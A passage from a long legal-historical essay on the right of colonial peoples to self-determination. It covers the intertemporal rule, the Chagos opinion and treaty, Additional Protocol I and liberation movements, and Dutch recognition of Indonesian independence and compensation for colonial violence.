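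Her evidence shows that the idea of a legal right predated 1960, but not that the right was binding law in 1952, which she did not claim. She concluded that custom had formed by 1960 and described Resolution 1514 as "crystallizing" it. By her count, only nine territories became independent between the Charter and the resolution, compared with 35 in the next five years, so there was little practice before 1960. She also gives the vote on Resolution 1514 as 97 to none with four abstentions, while the Court gives it as 89 to none with nine. The error matters a little because the abstentions are the best argument against her.

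Thirteen of the fourteen judges agreed that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation. Judge Donoghue dissented, but her vote does not show that she thought the right arose after 1965, because she objected to the Court answering the Assembly at all. She accepted that the Court had jurisdiction but voted, with Judge Tomka, against using it. An important argument for declining to answer was that the request concerned a territorial dispute between Britain and Mauritius, which the two states had not agreed to bring before the Court. Tomka lost that vote and then joined the majority on the substance, while Donoghue voted against every answer.

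### Continuing rule and the unfinished treaty

The Assembly had also asked about the consequences of Britain's continued administration of the islands. The Court answered this question under the law in force in 2019, when it gave its opinion. It found that Britain was committing "an unlawful act of a continuing character" and had to end its administration as rapidly as possible. The Court thus judged the separation by the law of the 1960s and Britain's continuing rule by the law of 2019, which is the distinction that Huber drew.

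The Court had reasoned similarly in 1971, in its opinion on Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate. It held that the later development of international law had made self-determination applicable to all non-self-governing territories. Sebutinde notes that the Court called Resolution 1514 an "important stage" in that development, which again suggests a gradual process. By 1995 the Court was treating respect for self-determination as a duty owed to all states, so any state has a legal interest in protecting it. In 2004 and 2024 it considered self-determination in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, which was not an overseas European colony.

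An advisory opinion does not take effect on its own. The General Assembly backed the Chagos opinion in May 2019 by 116 votes to six, and an international law of the sea tribunal later supported Mauritius's position as the coastal state, according to allAfrica's *Quand le droit se heurte à la puissance* (2026). Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. It provides that Mauritius is sovereign over the whole archipelago and that the base on Diego Garcia can stay for 99 years. Britain would pay £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million a year from the fourth, according to Nation.Cymru's *Draft law to ‘end fog of uncertainty’ over Chagos Islands rejected*.

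The treaty takes effect only when both governments confirm that they have completed their internal procedures, and Britain has not. In April 2026 it paused the necessary legislation because it lacked American support. allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* links the American change of mind to quarrels over Greenland and Britain's refusal to let the United States use Diego Garcia for attacks on Iran. On 4 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026) reports that on 27 November, with the treaty still not in force, the Mauritian foreign minister spoke of another course of action if the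 talks failed.

allAfrica's *Faute de ratification, Port-Louis pourrait saisir la justice* (2026) reports that Ramgoolam has insisted the treaty only recognises Mauritius's sovereignty and does not transfer it. In legal terms, he treats the treaty as declaratory rather than constitutive. If the treaty transfers the islands, Mauritius has no title until Britain ratifies it, but if it recognises an existing title, Mauritius already owns them and Britain is only late in acknowledging this.

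### What this means for 1945, 1952 and 1954

Indonesian nationalists proclaimed independence in August 1945, Britain declared an emergency in Kenya in October 1952, and Algerian nationalists began their armed rising in November 1954. Whether the right already existed at the time of each event depends on the date one accepts for its emergence. Nobody asked the Court about these events, and it confined its analysis to the years around the independence of Mauritius.

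| Date at which the right became law | Indonesia, August 1945 | Kenya, October 1952 | Algeria, November 1954 | Chagos, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Charter, October 1945 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With the resolutions of 1950 to 1952 | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| With Resolution 1514, December 1960 | No | No | No | Yes |
| With the declaration of 1970 | No | No | No | No |

The Indonesian proclamation came about two months before the Charter took effect, which is earlier than every date in the table. Its defenders need a different argument, such as later recognition by other states. Kenya is hard to classify because it falls between the Assembly's two resolutions of 1952. Algeria has a better claim, but only if resolutions that the colonial powers resisted could make law by themselves, and the Court did not hold that they could.

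Calling Resolution 1514 declaratory implies that the right was older than the resolution, but not how much older, so the description is not enough to justify the earlier cases. A right that formed in 1959 would fit the Court's description but would not have existed when someone took up arms in 1954.

The rule on continued existence does help with the later years of these conflicts, because France still governed Algeria and Britain still governed Kenya in 1961. If the right was law by December 1960, their rule had to satisfy it from then on, whatever had been true when the fighting started. In that case, a nationalist on trial in Algiers in 1961 could invoke a right of his people that one on trial in 1955 could not, even if both had done the same thing under the same article of the criminal code. The right alone would not have entitled either of them to an acquittal.

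### Who gains from the rule

Critics charge that the intertemporal rule protects colonial powers, and much in the history supports them. The states that acquired colonies also made the law on acquiring them, and the people they conquered had no say in it, so judging those conquests by the law of the time means judging the conquerors by their own rules. Huber's award is an example. He treated the acquisition of regions inhabited by "savages or semi-civilised peoples" as governed by its own law, and the two governments had agreed beforehand that Palmas could belong only to one of them.

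The usual reply is based on legal certainty, since governments and individuals can only follow rules that exist when they act. If every change in the law applied retroactively, no border, treaty or sale of land would be safe, and a new government could punish people for things that were lawful when they did them. Former colonies need this protection too. Mauritius could claim the Chagos islands largely because Britain had administered them as part of the colony of Mauritius, and the International Court of Justice took that colonial unit as its starting point. Refusing to give any effect to colonial law would have damaged the Mauritian case.

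The reply is convincing about borders and punishments, but less convincing about compensation, because it explains why a state should not face consequences for breaking a rule that did not yet exist but not why the victims should bear the whole loss. The rule on continued existence partly corrects this unfairness, since a colonial power cannot rely on an old title forever, but it does not help people whose injury was complete before the law changed.

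This is why the argument has returned in the debate on reparations. In 2025 the African Union tried to establish a common position on reparations among its 55 members. On 25 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by Ghana, that declared the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity and supported claims for reparations. The vote was 123 to three, with 52 abstentions. The American representative applied the rule on creation to slavery, arguing that nobody has a legal claim to reparations for acts that international law did not forbid at the time (ETV Bharat, *UN Resolution Urges Reparations For Slavery's 'Historical Wrongs'*, 2026).

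Ghana's foreign minister answered that "justice does not expire with time", according to Black Enterprise's *United Nations Calls For Reparations* (2026). This is a weak legal reply, because the American objection was that there had been no legal wrong, not that the claim had come too late. The resolution's argument that the consequences of slavery still shape people's lives is stronger, because it bases the claim on present conditions, to which today's law applies.

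It also stretches the reasoning of the Chagos opinion. Britain was still governing the islands in 2019, so its unlawful act was continuing, whereas the slave trade ended long ago and only its effects continue. Britain and all 27 members of the European Union abstained in the vote on the resolution, and three states voted against it, so it is much weaker evidence of a shared legal belief than Resolution 1514.

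In August 2026 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination took a different approach. It concluded that states are "legally obliged" to provide reparations for the harms of slavery and its continuing consequences, as allAfrica's *UN Committee Presents Legal Case for Broad Slavery Reparations* (2026) reports. It based this duty on a binding 1965 convention on racial discrimination, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN committee says countries must consider reparations for slave trade*. A 1965 treaty can't have made the eighteenth-century slave trade illegal, so the committee's argument avoids the American objection only to the extent that the wrong to be repaired is racial discrimination that states still practise or tolerate.

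## How outlawed fighters gained a legal status

Even where a people had a right to independence, a colonial court could punish the individuals who fought for it. In a war between states, an enemy who captures soldiers must hold them as prisoners of war. It may try them for war crimes but may not punish them simply for fighting. Lawyers call people with this immunity combatants. A guerrilla captured in a colony was normally not a combatant, because the law treated his war as an internal matter for the colonial power. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states kept this rule because granting combatant status means giving up the right to punish people for taking part in a war, and no government would promise that in advance to its own rebels.

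### Common Article 3

The four Geneva Conventions of August 1949 protect the victims of war, and almost all of their articles apply only to wars between states. The exception is Article 3, which lawyers call common Article 3 because it appears in all four. According to the commentary *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016), this was the first time states agreed to regulate internal armed conflicts by treaty.

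Common Article 3 requires both sides to treat captured fighters and civilians humanely. It bans murder, torture and hostage-taking, and allows sentences and executions only after a judgment by a regular court with basic guarantees of fairness. A colonial army bound by the article could not lawfully torture a captured rebel or shoot him on the spot. But a court could still sentence him to death for rebellion or for possessing a rifle if local law allowed it.

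### The Assembly and armed struggle

Resolution 1514 called for an end to repression but included no right of rebellion. The General Assembly moved closer to one in Resolution 2105 of December 1965, which recognised the legitimacy of colonial peoples' struggle for independence. It also invited states to help national liberation movements, which are organisations that the UN or a regional body accepted as representing a people under colonial or similar rule. In October 1970 the Assembly called the continuation of colonialism a crime in Resolution 2621, but it did not acquit anyone who had fought the colonial powers.

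The word "struggle" could mean strikes and petitions or guerrilla war, and the Declaration on Friendly Relations, Resolution 2625 of October 1970, did not settle which. It forbade states to use force to deprive peoples of self-determination, and it let peoples who resisted such force seek and receive support in accordance with the Charter. Governments that armed guerrillas could argue that weapons counted as support, while those that objected could answer that the Charter bans force between states with few exceptions, and that arming rebels abroad is not one of them. The General Assembly adopted the declaration by consensus, which would have been difficult if the text had settled this dispute. Article 7 of the Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression also leaves the question open. It preserves the right of peoples under colonial and racist regimes to struggle and receive support but does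 not mention arms.

The wording was much clearer when a majority could pass a text over objections. On 7 November 1973 the Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, voted on a draft resolution paragraph by paragraph, as recorded in the United Nations' *2019th meeting* (1973). The committee approved the first paragraph, on the right to self-determination, by 102 votes to two, with 14 abstentions. The second paragraph, which affirmed that peoples could fight colonial and foreign domination by all available means, "including armed struggle", passed by only 82 to 12, with 23 abstentions. France, the United States and four other countries voted for the first paragraph and against the second because they accepted a right to independence but would not endorse fighting for it.

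Costa Rica objected that the second paragraph amounted to approving violence such as terrorism and aircraft hijacking. Hungary replied that colonised peoples would rather win independence peacefully but could not choose the means. Both were partly right. A ruler who refuses to negotiate may leave a people little choice about whether to fight, but fighters can still choose whether to attack soldiers or airline passengers, and the phrase "all available means" does not distinguish between these targets.

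In Resolution 3103 of December 1973, the Assembly treated wars against colonial and racist regimes as international conflicts and called for captured fighters to receive prisoner-of-war treatment under the Geneva Conventions. Like Resolution 1514, it was only a recommendation. Gros Espiell (1980) records in *The Right to Self-Determination*, a study for the UN, that in November 1975 the Assembly again affirmed the legitimacy of armed struggle.

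### Guinea-Bissau

In September 1973, nationalists who had been fighting Portugal for about ten years in its West African colony of Guinea declared the independent state of Guinea-Bissau. The UN General Assembly welcomed the declaration that autumn, although Portuguese troops were still fighting there.

Recognizing Guinea-Bissau as a state in 1973 was probably premature by the test of stable, independent control that the League of Nations' jurists applied to Finland in 1920. But self-determination partly made up for the new state's incomplete control. Most governments no longer treated Portugal as the territory's lawful ruler, so they gave less weight to the presence of Portuguese troops.

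Jamaica told the Third Committee that it was proud to have been one of the first countries to recognise Guinea-Bissau, and that the country's achievements showed "the legitimacy of armed struggle" against colonial rule. It regretted that the sponsors had removed every mention of Guinea-Bissau from the draft, but said it understood why.

Recognition could also change the fighters' legal status. For governments that recognised Guinea-Bissau, the war was now between two states. Once the new state joined the Geneva Conventions, its soldiers could claim combatant status under the ordinary rules. But a guerrilla in a Portuguese prison needed Portugal to accept that status, and Portugal did not recognise Guinea-Bissau until 1974, after the revolution in Lisbon.

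### What Additional Protocol I changed

Unlike Assembly resolutions, a treaty could bind the states that joined it. In 1974 Switzerland convened a conference of about 700 delegates in Geneva to update the Conventions. According to *Wars of national liberation* (Oxford University Press, 2018), the debate on one draft rule took weeks and almost made the conference collapse. That rule became Article 1(4) of Additional Protocol I, which the conference adopted in 1977.

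Article 1(4) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* covers conflicts in which "peoples are fighting against colonial domination and alien occupation and against racist ..." to exercise their right of self-determination. The Protocol treats these as international conflicts, even when they take place entirely inside one state's borders. Hundreds of rules that previously applied only between states, including those on prisoners of war, therefore apply to them too.

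A liberation movement cannot ratify a treaty because it isn't a state, so the drafters gave it another way to accept the rules. Under Article 96(3), the authority representing a people may send a declaration to Switzerland, the Protocol's depositary (official record-keeper). The Conventions and the Protocol then apply to the movement immediately, and it takes on the same rights and obligations as the state it is fighting (Fortin, 2015, *Unilateral Declaration by Polisario under API accepted by Swiss Federal Council*). This procedure is available only if that state has joined the Protocol, so a government can avoid it by not joining.

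Article 43 also requires the movement's forces to be organised, under a responsible command, and subject to an internal disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. The enemy need not recognise the authority in charge. Members of such forces are combatants with a right to take part in the fighting, and under Article 44 they become prisoners of war if the enemy captures them.

Article 44 also requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for one. The drafters accepted that the nature of the fighting sometimes makes this impossible for guerrillas. In that case, a fighter keeps his status if he carries his weapon openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him moving into position for an attack. If he is captured while failing to do this, he loses prisoner-of-war status, but his captors must still give him equivalent protections,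 including at his trial.

Under the Protocol, a guerrilla who breaks other rules, for example by bombing a market, remains a prisoner of war. His captors can try him for the war crime, but not just for having fought. The Protocol's conditions also endanger civilians, because soldiers are more likely to shoot a farmer if they cannot tell him from a guerrilla until shortly before an attack.

### Should the cause matter?

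The United States signed the Protocol in December 1977 but never ratified it. In 1987 President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", partly because it gave special status to wars of national liberation, a concept he called vague, subjective and politicised.

The American refusal rested on an old principle that the rules for conduct in war should not depend on who was right to go to war. A soldier in an aggressor's army is entitled to the same treatment as one defending his country. Almost every army believes its cause is just, and if protection depended on the cause, each would have an excuse to deny it to its prisoners. Critics argued that Article 1(4) broke this principle by making the applicable rules depend on what people were fighting for.

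Defenders could reply that the Protocol's preamble forbids any adverse distinction based on the parties' causes. According to a statement reproduced by the ICRC, Australia supported Article 1 on the understanding that the rules would apply equally to all parties, and said its support implied no opinion on the legitimacy of any particular movement. If the Protocol had bound both sides in Guinea-Bissau, a captured Portuguese conscript would have had the same rights as a captured guerrilla.

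This shows that the rules are equal within a war, but they can still differ between wars. Two rebel armies could have the same discipline and uniforms, with one fighting a colonial power and the other a home-grown dictator. Members of the first can become prisoners of war, while members of the second get only the minimum protection for internal conflicts and can face execution for rebellion. The critics have a point because this difference depends on the cause.

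A better defence is that the Declaration on Friendly Relations gives a colony a status separate from its ruler's territory, so a war between a colony and its ruler is not really internal. This argument works well for Guinea-Bissau but less well for South Africa, where a racist government ruled an independent state.

A study reposted by Tamil Nation also argues that humanity suffers if states keep liberation movements outside the formal law of war. A guerrilla who faces execution however he fights has less reason to carry his rifle openly or spare his prisoners, and combatant status gives him a reason to do both.

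The more serious problem was practical. Article 1(4) could help a government's prisoners only if that government admitted it was a colonial power, an alien occupier or a racist regime. Portugal joined the Protocol only after giving up its colonies, and South Africa only after apartheid ended. Israel never joined. South Africa's truth commission found that the apartheid government stayed out mainly because it thought Article 1(4) was meant to legitimise the liberation movements, according to the copy of the commission's report published by the public broadcaster SABC. George Aldrich, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, predicted in the 1990s that the article would become a dead letter.

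### Two trials under South African rule

The Protocol came up in South Africa's courts even though South Africa had refused to join it. South Africa also ruled Namibia, then called South West Africa, where the South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO) was fighting for independence. In 1982 Judge Bethune had to sentence three young SWAPO members there, and the ICRC's *South Africa, Sagarius and Others* reproduces his reasons.

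The three had crossed from Angola in April 1981 in a group of 22 carrying firearms, ammunition and explosives. South African forces killed the others or drove them back across the border. The group wore SWAPO's characteristic uniform, and the judge accepted that the clashes took place in what could be called a war situation. He found the three guilty of taking part in terrorist activities, an offence punishable by death.

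The defence called John Dugard, a professor of international law. He testified that South Africa had not joined the Protocol, that it was too early to call the Protocol customary law, and that the court had no choice but to try the men as criminals. But he argued that the court could consider the new development when deciding whether to impose a death sentence, because a state may not execute a prisoner of war for military acts that were not war crimes.

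Bethune agreed, holding that he could not declare the men prisoners of war but had to consider the trend in international law when deciding on the death penalty. He sentenced two of them to nine years in prison and the third to eleven. A rule that did not bind South Africa was thus part of the reason he did not sentence them to death, but he also considered their youth, their clean records and the likelihood that others had exploited them. He noted too that the World Court and the UN regarded South Africa's presence in Namibia as illegal, and that the three probably saw their fight as legitimate.

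Five years later, a defendant named Petane faced three counts of terrorism and three of attempted murder in Cape Town. He belonged to the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid. He refused to plead, and his lawyer argued that Protocol I had become customary law, which was part of South African law, so the court had to apply the Protocol's rules on prisoners of war.

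In *S v. Petane*, decided on 3 November 1987 and reproduced by the ICRC, Judge Conradie accepted that customary international law could bind a South African court but found that the Protocol was not part of it. The defence had relied on the UN's repeated condemnations of South Africa. Conradie answered that these showed dislike of the country's policies, not acceptance of a particular rule, and that custom "is founded on practice, not on preaching". He also thought that a state's refusal to ratify a treaty was strong evidence that it did not accept the treaty's rules, and that too few countries faced wars of this kind for a general practice to develop.

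The ANC's position weakened Petane's case further. In 1980 its president, Oliver Tambo, had signed a declaration promising to respect the Conventions and the Protocol "wherever practically possible". Conradie cited a scholar who noted that the promise was conditional and apparently had not been sent to the Swiss government, a step Article 96(3) requires. The judge concluded that neither side had accepted the Protocol. He let the trial proceed, and in December the court sentenced Petane to 17 years, according to *Masibuku and Madonsela*, a contemporary report on political trials.

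Conradie had good support for denying that the Protocol itself was customary law, since even Dugard had thought in 1982 that it was too early to call it custom. Two of his other arguments are weaker. He approved of the view that an Assembly resolution cannot even be evidence of a legal belief, but the International Court of Justice treated Resolution 1514 as such evidence in 2019. He also argued that a rule could not become custom if it concerned only a few states, but by that reasoning there could hardly have been a customary duty to give up colonies, since few states had them.

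### The Polisario declaration

Switzerland accepted an Article 96(3) declaration for the first time in 2015. It came from the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony claimed by Morocco. Several movements, including SWAPO and the ANC, had tried before, but they were fighting states that had not joined the Protocol, whereas Morocco had ratified it in June 2011.

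The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2015) announced that Polisario's declaration had taken effect on 23 June but gave no legal reasons. A researcher writing for Oxford University Press obtained an internal Swiss memorandum that explained the decision. Swiss officials had concluded that the people of Western Sahara had a right to self-determination, that Polisario in fact represented them, and that Morocco was acting as an alien occupying power. Since Morocco had joined the Protocol, they thought Switzerland had to accept the declaration.

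Morocco's foreign minister protested within a week. In a letter circulated by the Swiss Federal Council (2015), he accused Switzerland of disregarding its responsibilities as depositary and called Polisario a separatist movement set up in Algeria. However, acceptance did not make Polisario a state or decide who owned Western Sahara. Fortin expected it to affect Morocco more than Polisario, which had long claimed to follow the Conventions. Morocco had denied that it had obligations to Polisario under the Conventions. In the early 1990s it had refused to take back its own captured soldiers, reportedly because this would have meant admitting there was an armed conflict.

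### Too late for Indonesia, Kenya and Algeria

None of these changes applied to the wars in Indonesia, Kenya or Algeria. The Algerian war, the last of the three, ended in 1962, three years before the Assembly first recognised the legitimacy of the anti-colonial struggle, and the Protocol entered into force only in December 1978. Common Article 3 is older, but it would not have prevented a fighter's prosecution in any of the three wars. The Algerian nationalists' provisional government tried to overcome this by acceding to the Geneva Conventions itself during the war.

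Under Article 75 of the Protocol, if the penalty for an offence becomes lighter after someone commits it, the offender must benefit. But this applies only to people in conflicts that the Protocol covers, so it could not help a man whom a colonial court had sentenced in the 1950s for carrying a gun.

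## Indonesia: independence recognised, then backdated, by the former ruler

In 1930 a colonial court in Bandung tried Sukarno, the leader of the Indonesian National Party. The prosecution argued that the party aimed to overthrow Dutch rule. Unlike Gandhi, who had pleaded guilty at his own trial eight years earlier, Sukarno fought the case. In a long defence speech, later known as "Indonesia Accuses", he argued that colonial exploitation had produced the nationalist movement. The court sentenced him to four years in prison.

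Fifteen years later he declared Indonesia independent. The Netherlands went to war over that declaration and lost the colony. Since 2005 it has twice moved towards accepting the date of the declaration as the date of independence, each time without accepting the legal consequences.

### From the proclamation to the transfer

Japan occupied the Dutch East Indies during the Second World War and agreed to surrender on 15 August 1945. Two days later Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta proclaimed the Republic of Indonesia. The Netherlands refused to recognise it and set out to retake the colony.

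The two sides alternated between talks and fighting, according to a chronology in the District Court of The Hague's *Court ruling* (2011) on a massacre during the war. In March 1947 they signed the Linggadjati Agreement, which promised the republic independence by 1 January 1949. They disagreed about what it meant, and in July Dutch troops attacked. The Dutch government called this a police action, which implied that it was restoring order on its own territory. A second police action followed in December 1948.

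The UN Security Council had meanwhile set up a Committee of Good Offices to assist negotiations, and its observers investigated the conduct of Dutch troops. A colonial power could therefore no longer count on other governments to treat such a war as its domestic affair. The two sides declared a ceasefire in August 1949, and the Netherlands transferred sovereignty on 27 December. The Netherlands withdrew partly under American pressure, according to DutchNews' *NL “recognises” August 1945 as Indonesian independence date* (2023).

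The transfer took place eleven years before Resolution 1514, when the Charter still treated self-determination as a principle. Indonesia became independent because the republic kept fighting, outsiders pushed the Netherlands to negotiate, and the Netherlands recognised the new state. The transfer changed the law only from that day on, so under Dutch law the men who had fought for the republic before December 1949 had still been rebels. It therefore doesn't fit any of the three senses of retroactive legitimation.

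### What depends on the date

If Indonesia became independent in 1945 rather than 1949, Dutch soldiers invaded a foreign state, as an observer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Indonesian critics ask* pointed out, and were not fighting rebels inside their own kingdom. The laws of war between states would then have covered the fighting, captured republican soldiers would have had a claim to be prisoners of war, and Indonesia would have a stronger case for reparations.

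The earlier date is hard to defend on strictly legal grounds. The republic was proclaimed two days after the Japanese surrender and did not yet have the stable government that the League of Nations' jurists had required of Finland. But by March 1947 the Netherlands was signing agreements with the republic, which suggests that the republic had a functioning government by then. A date between the proclamation and the handover may be the most accurate.

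The Netherlands could also settle the matter unilaterally, by declaring that it now treats Indonesia as having been a state from an earlier date and accepting the consequences. This would come close to changing the law retroactively.

### Bot's moral acceptance

Bernard Bot, the Dutch foreign minister in 2005, had spent part of his childhood in a Japanese internment camp in the Indies. On 15 August that year he spoke in The Hague at a ceremony marking sixty years since Japan's surrender, before flying to Jakarta for Indonesia's independence celebrations. In *De verkeerde kant van de geschiedenis* ("The wrong side of history"), Bot (2005) said he would tell Indonesians that their independence had begun de facto on 17 August 1945. He said the Netherlands accepted this fact in a political and moral sense.

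Bot also said that the separation had taken longer and involved more military force than necessary, and that the large-scale use of force, in which almost 6,000 Dutch soldiers died, had put his country on the wrong side of history. He added that people could see this only afterwards, just as a climber sees the shortest way up only from the summit.

In Jakarta, Bot expressed "profound regret" for the suffering, and Dawn's *Dutch say sorry to Indonesia* reports that he was the first member of a Dutch government to attend the independence celebrations. He did not describe the Dutch acceptance of the 1945 date as legal. According to *The Validity of the August 17, 1945 Proclamation* (2010), a blog post sympathetic to Indonesian claimants, he told a television interviewer there that legal recognition had come at the end of 1949.

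Bot's statement is a clear case of re-evaluation with no change in law. It was also carefully worded, because "de facto" describes the situation in practice, and a government can admit that rebels controlled territory without admitting that they had a right to it.

### The widows of Rawagede

On 9 December 1947 Dutch soldiers under a Major Wijnen attacked Rawagede, a village in West Java, during operations against Indonesian forces. They executed much of the male population without trial. The Dutch put the number of dead at 150, while victims' associations consider 431 more realistic, according to DW. The Security Council's committee investigated and in January 1948 called the action "deliberate and ruthless". The Dutch government later acknowledged that its troops had found no weapons in the village and that no Dutch casualties had been recorded.

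The army commander, General Spoor, wrote in July 1948 that a court martial would certainly convict the major, but he was inclined to drop the case. The colony's procurator-general agreed, remarking that outside interference had apparently disappeared. In 1969 the Dutch government announced that it would not prosecute any of its soldiers for crimes in Indonesia.

Seven widows, a daughter and a wounded survivor sued the Dutch state in 2009, together with a foundation that supports victims. The state admitted that the executions had been unlawful but argued that the claim came too late. A 1924 law gave people five years to claim money from the government. The District Court of The Hague agreed that this period had ended on 31 December 1952 and rejected the widows' argument that it had begun only in 2005.

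The widows won because Dutch law lets a judge disregard a rule if relying on it would be unacceptable by standards of "reasonableness and fairness". The state argued that the law in force before 1992 did not allow this for an absolute time limit. The judges disagreed and found the case exceptional enough to disregard the limit. The state had killed its own unarmed subjects, had known almost immediately that this was wrong, and had then waited to see whether anyone would bring a claim. Time limits mainly protect defendants who can no longer find evidence, but the state admitted the facts, so it had little need for that protection. The judges also noted that the Netherlands had reopened claims arising from the Second World War, and that people who had lived through the events at Rawagede were still alive.

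That last reason also limited the judgment. The court allowed the claims of the widows and the survivor but rejected the daughter's, partly because she had not been born when the soldiers killed her father. It rejected the foundation's claims over the executions too.

The court insisted that the case was "explicitly not about facts that at the time were considered acceptable". This makes Rawagede unusual among later judgments on colonial rule. The executions were already illegal in 1947, and the general in charge knew it, so the judges were not applying modern standards to the past. They only removed the obstacle that had kept the victims from using the law of the time.

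The judgment is closest to the second sense of retroactive legitimation, declaring a right that already existed, but that right was the villagers' right not to be killed without trial. The court did not consider whether Indonesians had a right to independence, or whether any of them had been entitled to fight for it.

The court's reasoning depends on the 1949 date, which Indonesia rejects but which helped the widows of Rawagede to win. The court applied Dutch law because the soldiers had acted under Dutch colonial rule on territory that then belonged to the kingdom, and it stressed the state's duty to protect its subjects. If the men of Rawagede had been citizens of a foreign country since 1945, their widows would have needed another argument, probably from the laws of war.

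van den Herik (2012), in *Addressing Colonial Crimes through Reparations*, argues that the judgment doesn't directly help to form a rule of customary law on time limits for international crimes. In her view, its importance lies in pushing the Dutch state and society to look at the colonial past again. It did have successors at home, however. A Dutch appeals court later held that the time limit does not apply to allegations of colonial-era crimes by Dutch forces in Indonesia, as Courthouse News reported.

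### Extreme violence, but not war crimes

Since 1969 the Dutch government had held that its forces committed some excesses in Indonesia but behaved correctly as a whole. On 17 February 2022 three Dutch research institutes contradicted this, publishing the main results of a large study of the war. They found that Dutch forces had used extreme violence structurally, including torture, summary executions and the burning of villages. BenarNews' *Indonesia welcomes Netherlands recognizing its independence was in 1945, not 1949* reports that several right-wing parties called the study one-sided. The researchers had also examined Indonesian violence, especially in the months after the Japanese surrender, when the victims included Dutch, Eurasian, Moluccan, Chinese and Indonesian civilians.

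The prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologised on the day of publication. In the cabinet's fuller reply that December, *Tweede kabinetsreactie op de uitkomsten van het onderzoeksprogramma* (Rutte, 2022), he accepted the main conclusions and held the government, parliament, army and judicial authorities of the time chiefly responsible. But he refused to call the violence war crimes, arguing that before the Geneva Conventions of 1949, neither criminal law nor international law made violations of the laws of war punishable as war crimes in a non-international conflict. He granted that torture and summary executions would count as war crimes if soldiers committed them today.

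The cabinet applied the intertemporal rule to its predecessors. But its argument depends on the unstated premise that Indonesia was still Dutch, because otherwise the war was international.

Corinne Ellemeet, a Green MP, disputed the conclusion without relying on the date of independence. She argued that Article 38 of the military criminal code exempted soldiers from punishment only for violence that the laws of war allowed (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, *Onderzoeksprogramma Onafhankelijkheid, dekolonisatie, geweld en oorlog in Indonesië 1945-1950*, 14 June 2023). If those laws did not allow an act, ordinary criminal law applied, even in an internal conflict. Lawyers at the time called such acts "war crimes", she said, and moving the date of independence would change nothing. Ellemeet (2023) put much of this into a motion a few days later, *Gewijzigde motie van het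 lid Ellemeet c.s*.

The cabinet may be right about the legal name of the offence, and Ellemeet about whether the conduct was criminal. Spoor's letter of 1948 supports her on that point. The name mattered in practice because the Netherlands abolished the time limit for prosecuting war crimes in 1971. According to the researchers, the government of the day chose to let the time limit expire for crimes by Dutch soldiers in Indonesia and did not actively point this out to parliament. That the government had to make this choice suggests it was not so clear that these were not war crimes.

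### What Rutte recognised

In the same June 2023 debate, Rutte said the Netherlands recognised "fully and without reservation" that Indonesia became independent on 17 August 1945. He called the proclamation a historical fact and promised to consult Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, about a shared understanding of the date.

Taken alone, these words fit the second sense of retroactive legitimation. A government that recognises without reservation that a country became independent in 1945 seems to declare that the country was already a state when the Dutch army was fighting it.

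His spokesman withdrew most of this within hours. He said the new date would have no legal relevance and the UN would go on using 1949 as well (DutchNews). He also told the public broadcaster that the recognition had nothing to do with whether the Netherlands had waged war on an independent country (BenarNews). The Star's *Indonesia independence recognised* reported that the government still dated the legal transfer of sovereignty to 27 December 1949.

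Because of these limits, the 2023 statement adds little in law to what Bot said in 2005, and it too belongs to the third sense. The limits also protected the cabinet's position on war crimes, since full legal recognition would have undermined the claim that the conflict was internal. Some members of parliament still thought Rutte had gone too far. Five days after the statement, De Roon and Fritsma asked the government to withdraw the recognition (*Motie van de leden De Roon en Fritsma*, 2023).

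Widodo's first response was "It's good, but we'll have to see." Others were more critical. Jeffry Pondaag, who chairs the foundation that had sued over Rawagede, called the statement a "huge insult" in the South China Morning Post. The Jakarta Post's editorial *What a Dutch treat* (2023) suggested that the Netherlands would do well to revise its colonial history if it was sincere about knowing its past.

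Two years later, shortly after the eightieth anniversary of the proclamation, Wisse (2025), in *Why the Dutch have to recognize Indonesian independence from Aug. 17, 1945*, complained that the Netherlands still treated 27 December 1949 as the date of independence. In his view, Rutte had only acknowledged that Sukarno made a declaration on 17 August 1945 and that Indonesians therefore celebrate that day. Wisse called Rutte's statement wordplay to dodge a question. His criticism is harsh, since an official admission can matter to people even if it changes no law, but he describes the legal position fairly.

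Compensation has developed separately from the argument about the date, and none of the payments requires the Netherlands to accept that Indonesia was independent in 1945. The Dutch state pays widows and children of men whom Dutch soldiers summarily executed at Rawagede, in South Sulawesi and in comparable cases elsewhere. In 2022 the cabinet extended the scheme until the end of 2030. During the 2023 debate, the MP Sjoerd Sjoerdsma asked the government to use a list of more than 900 documented victims to find surviving relatives, and to compensate victims of torture and rape as well. The foreign minister reported on claims of this kind in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). His ministry had paid an Indonesian foundation to publicise the scheme, and claims made through the foundation rose, according to answers to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer.

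### The Moluccan objection

Many people from the Moluccas, islands in eastern Indonesia, fought for the Dutch and hoped for a state of their own within a federal Indonesia. In 1949 the Netherlands transferred sovereignty to a federation, the United States of Indonesia. On 25 April 1950 Moluccan leaders proclaimed the Republic of the South Moluccas (RMS), which never gained recognition. About 12,500 Moluccan soldiers and family members settled in the Netherlands, where the army dismissed many of the soldiers on arrival.

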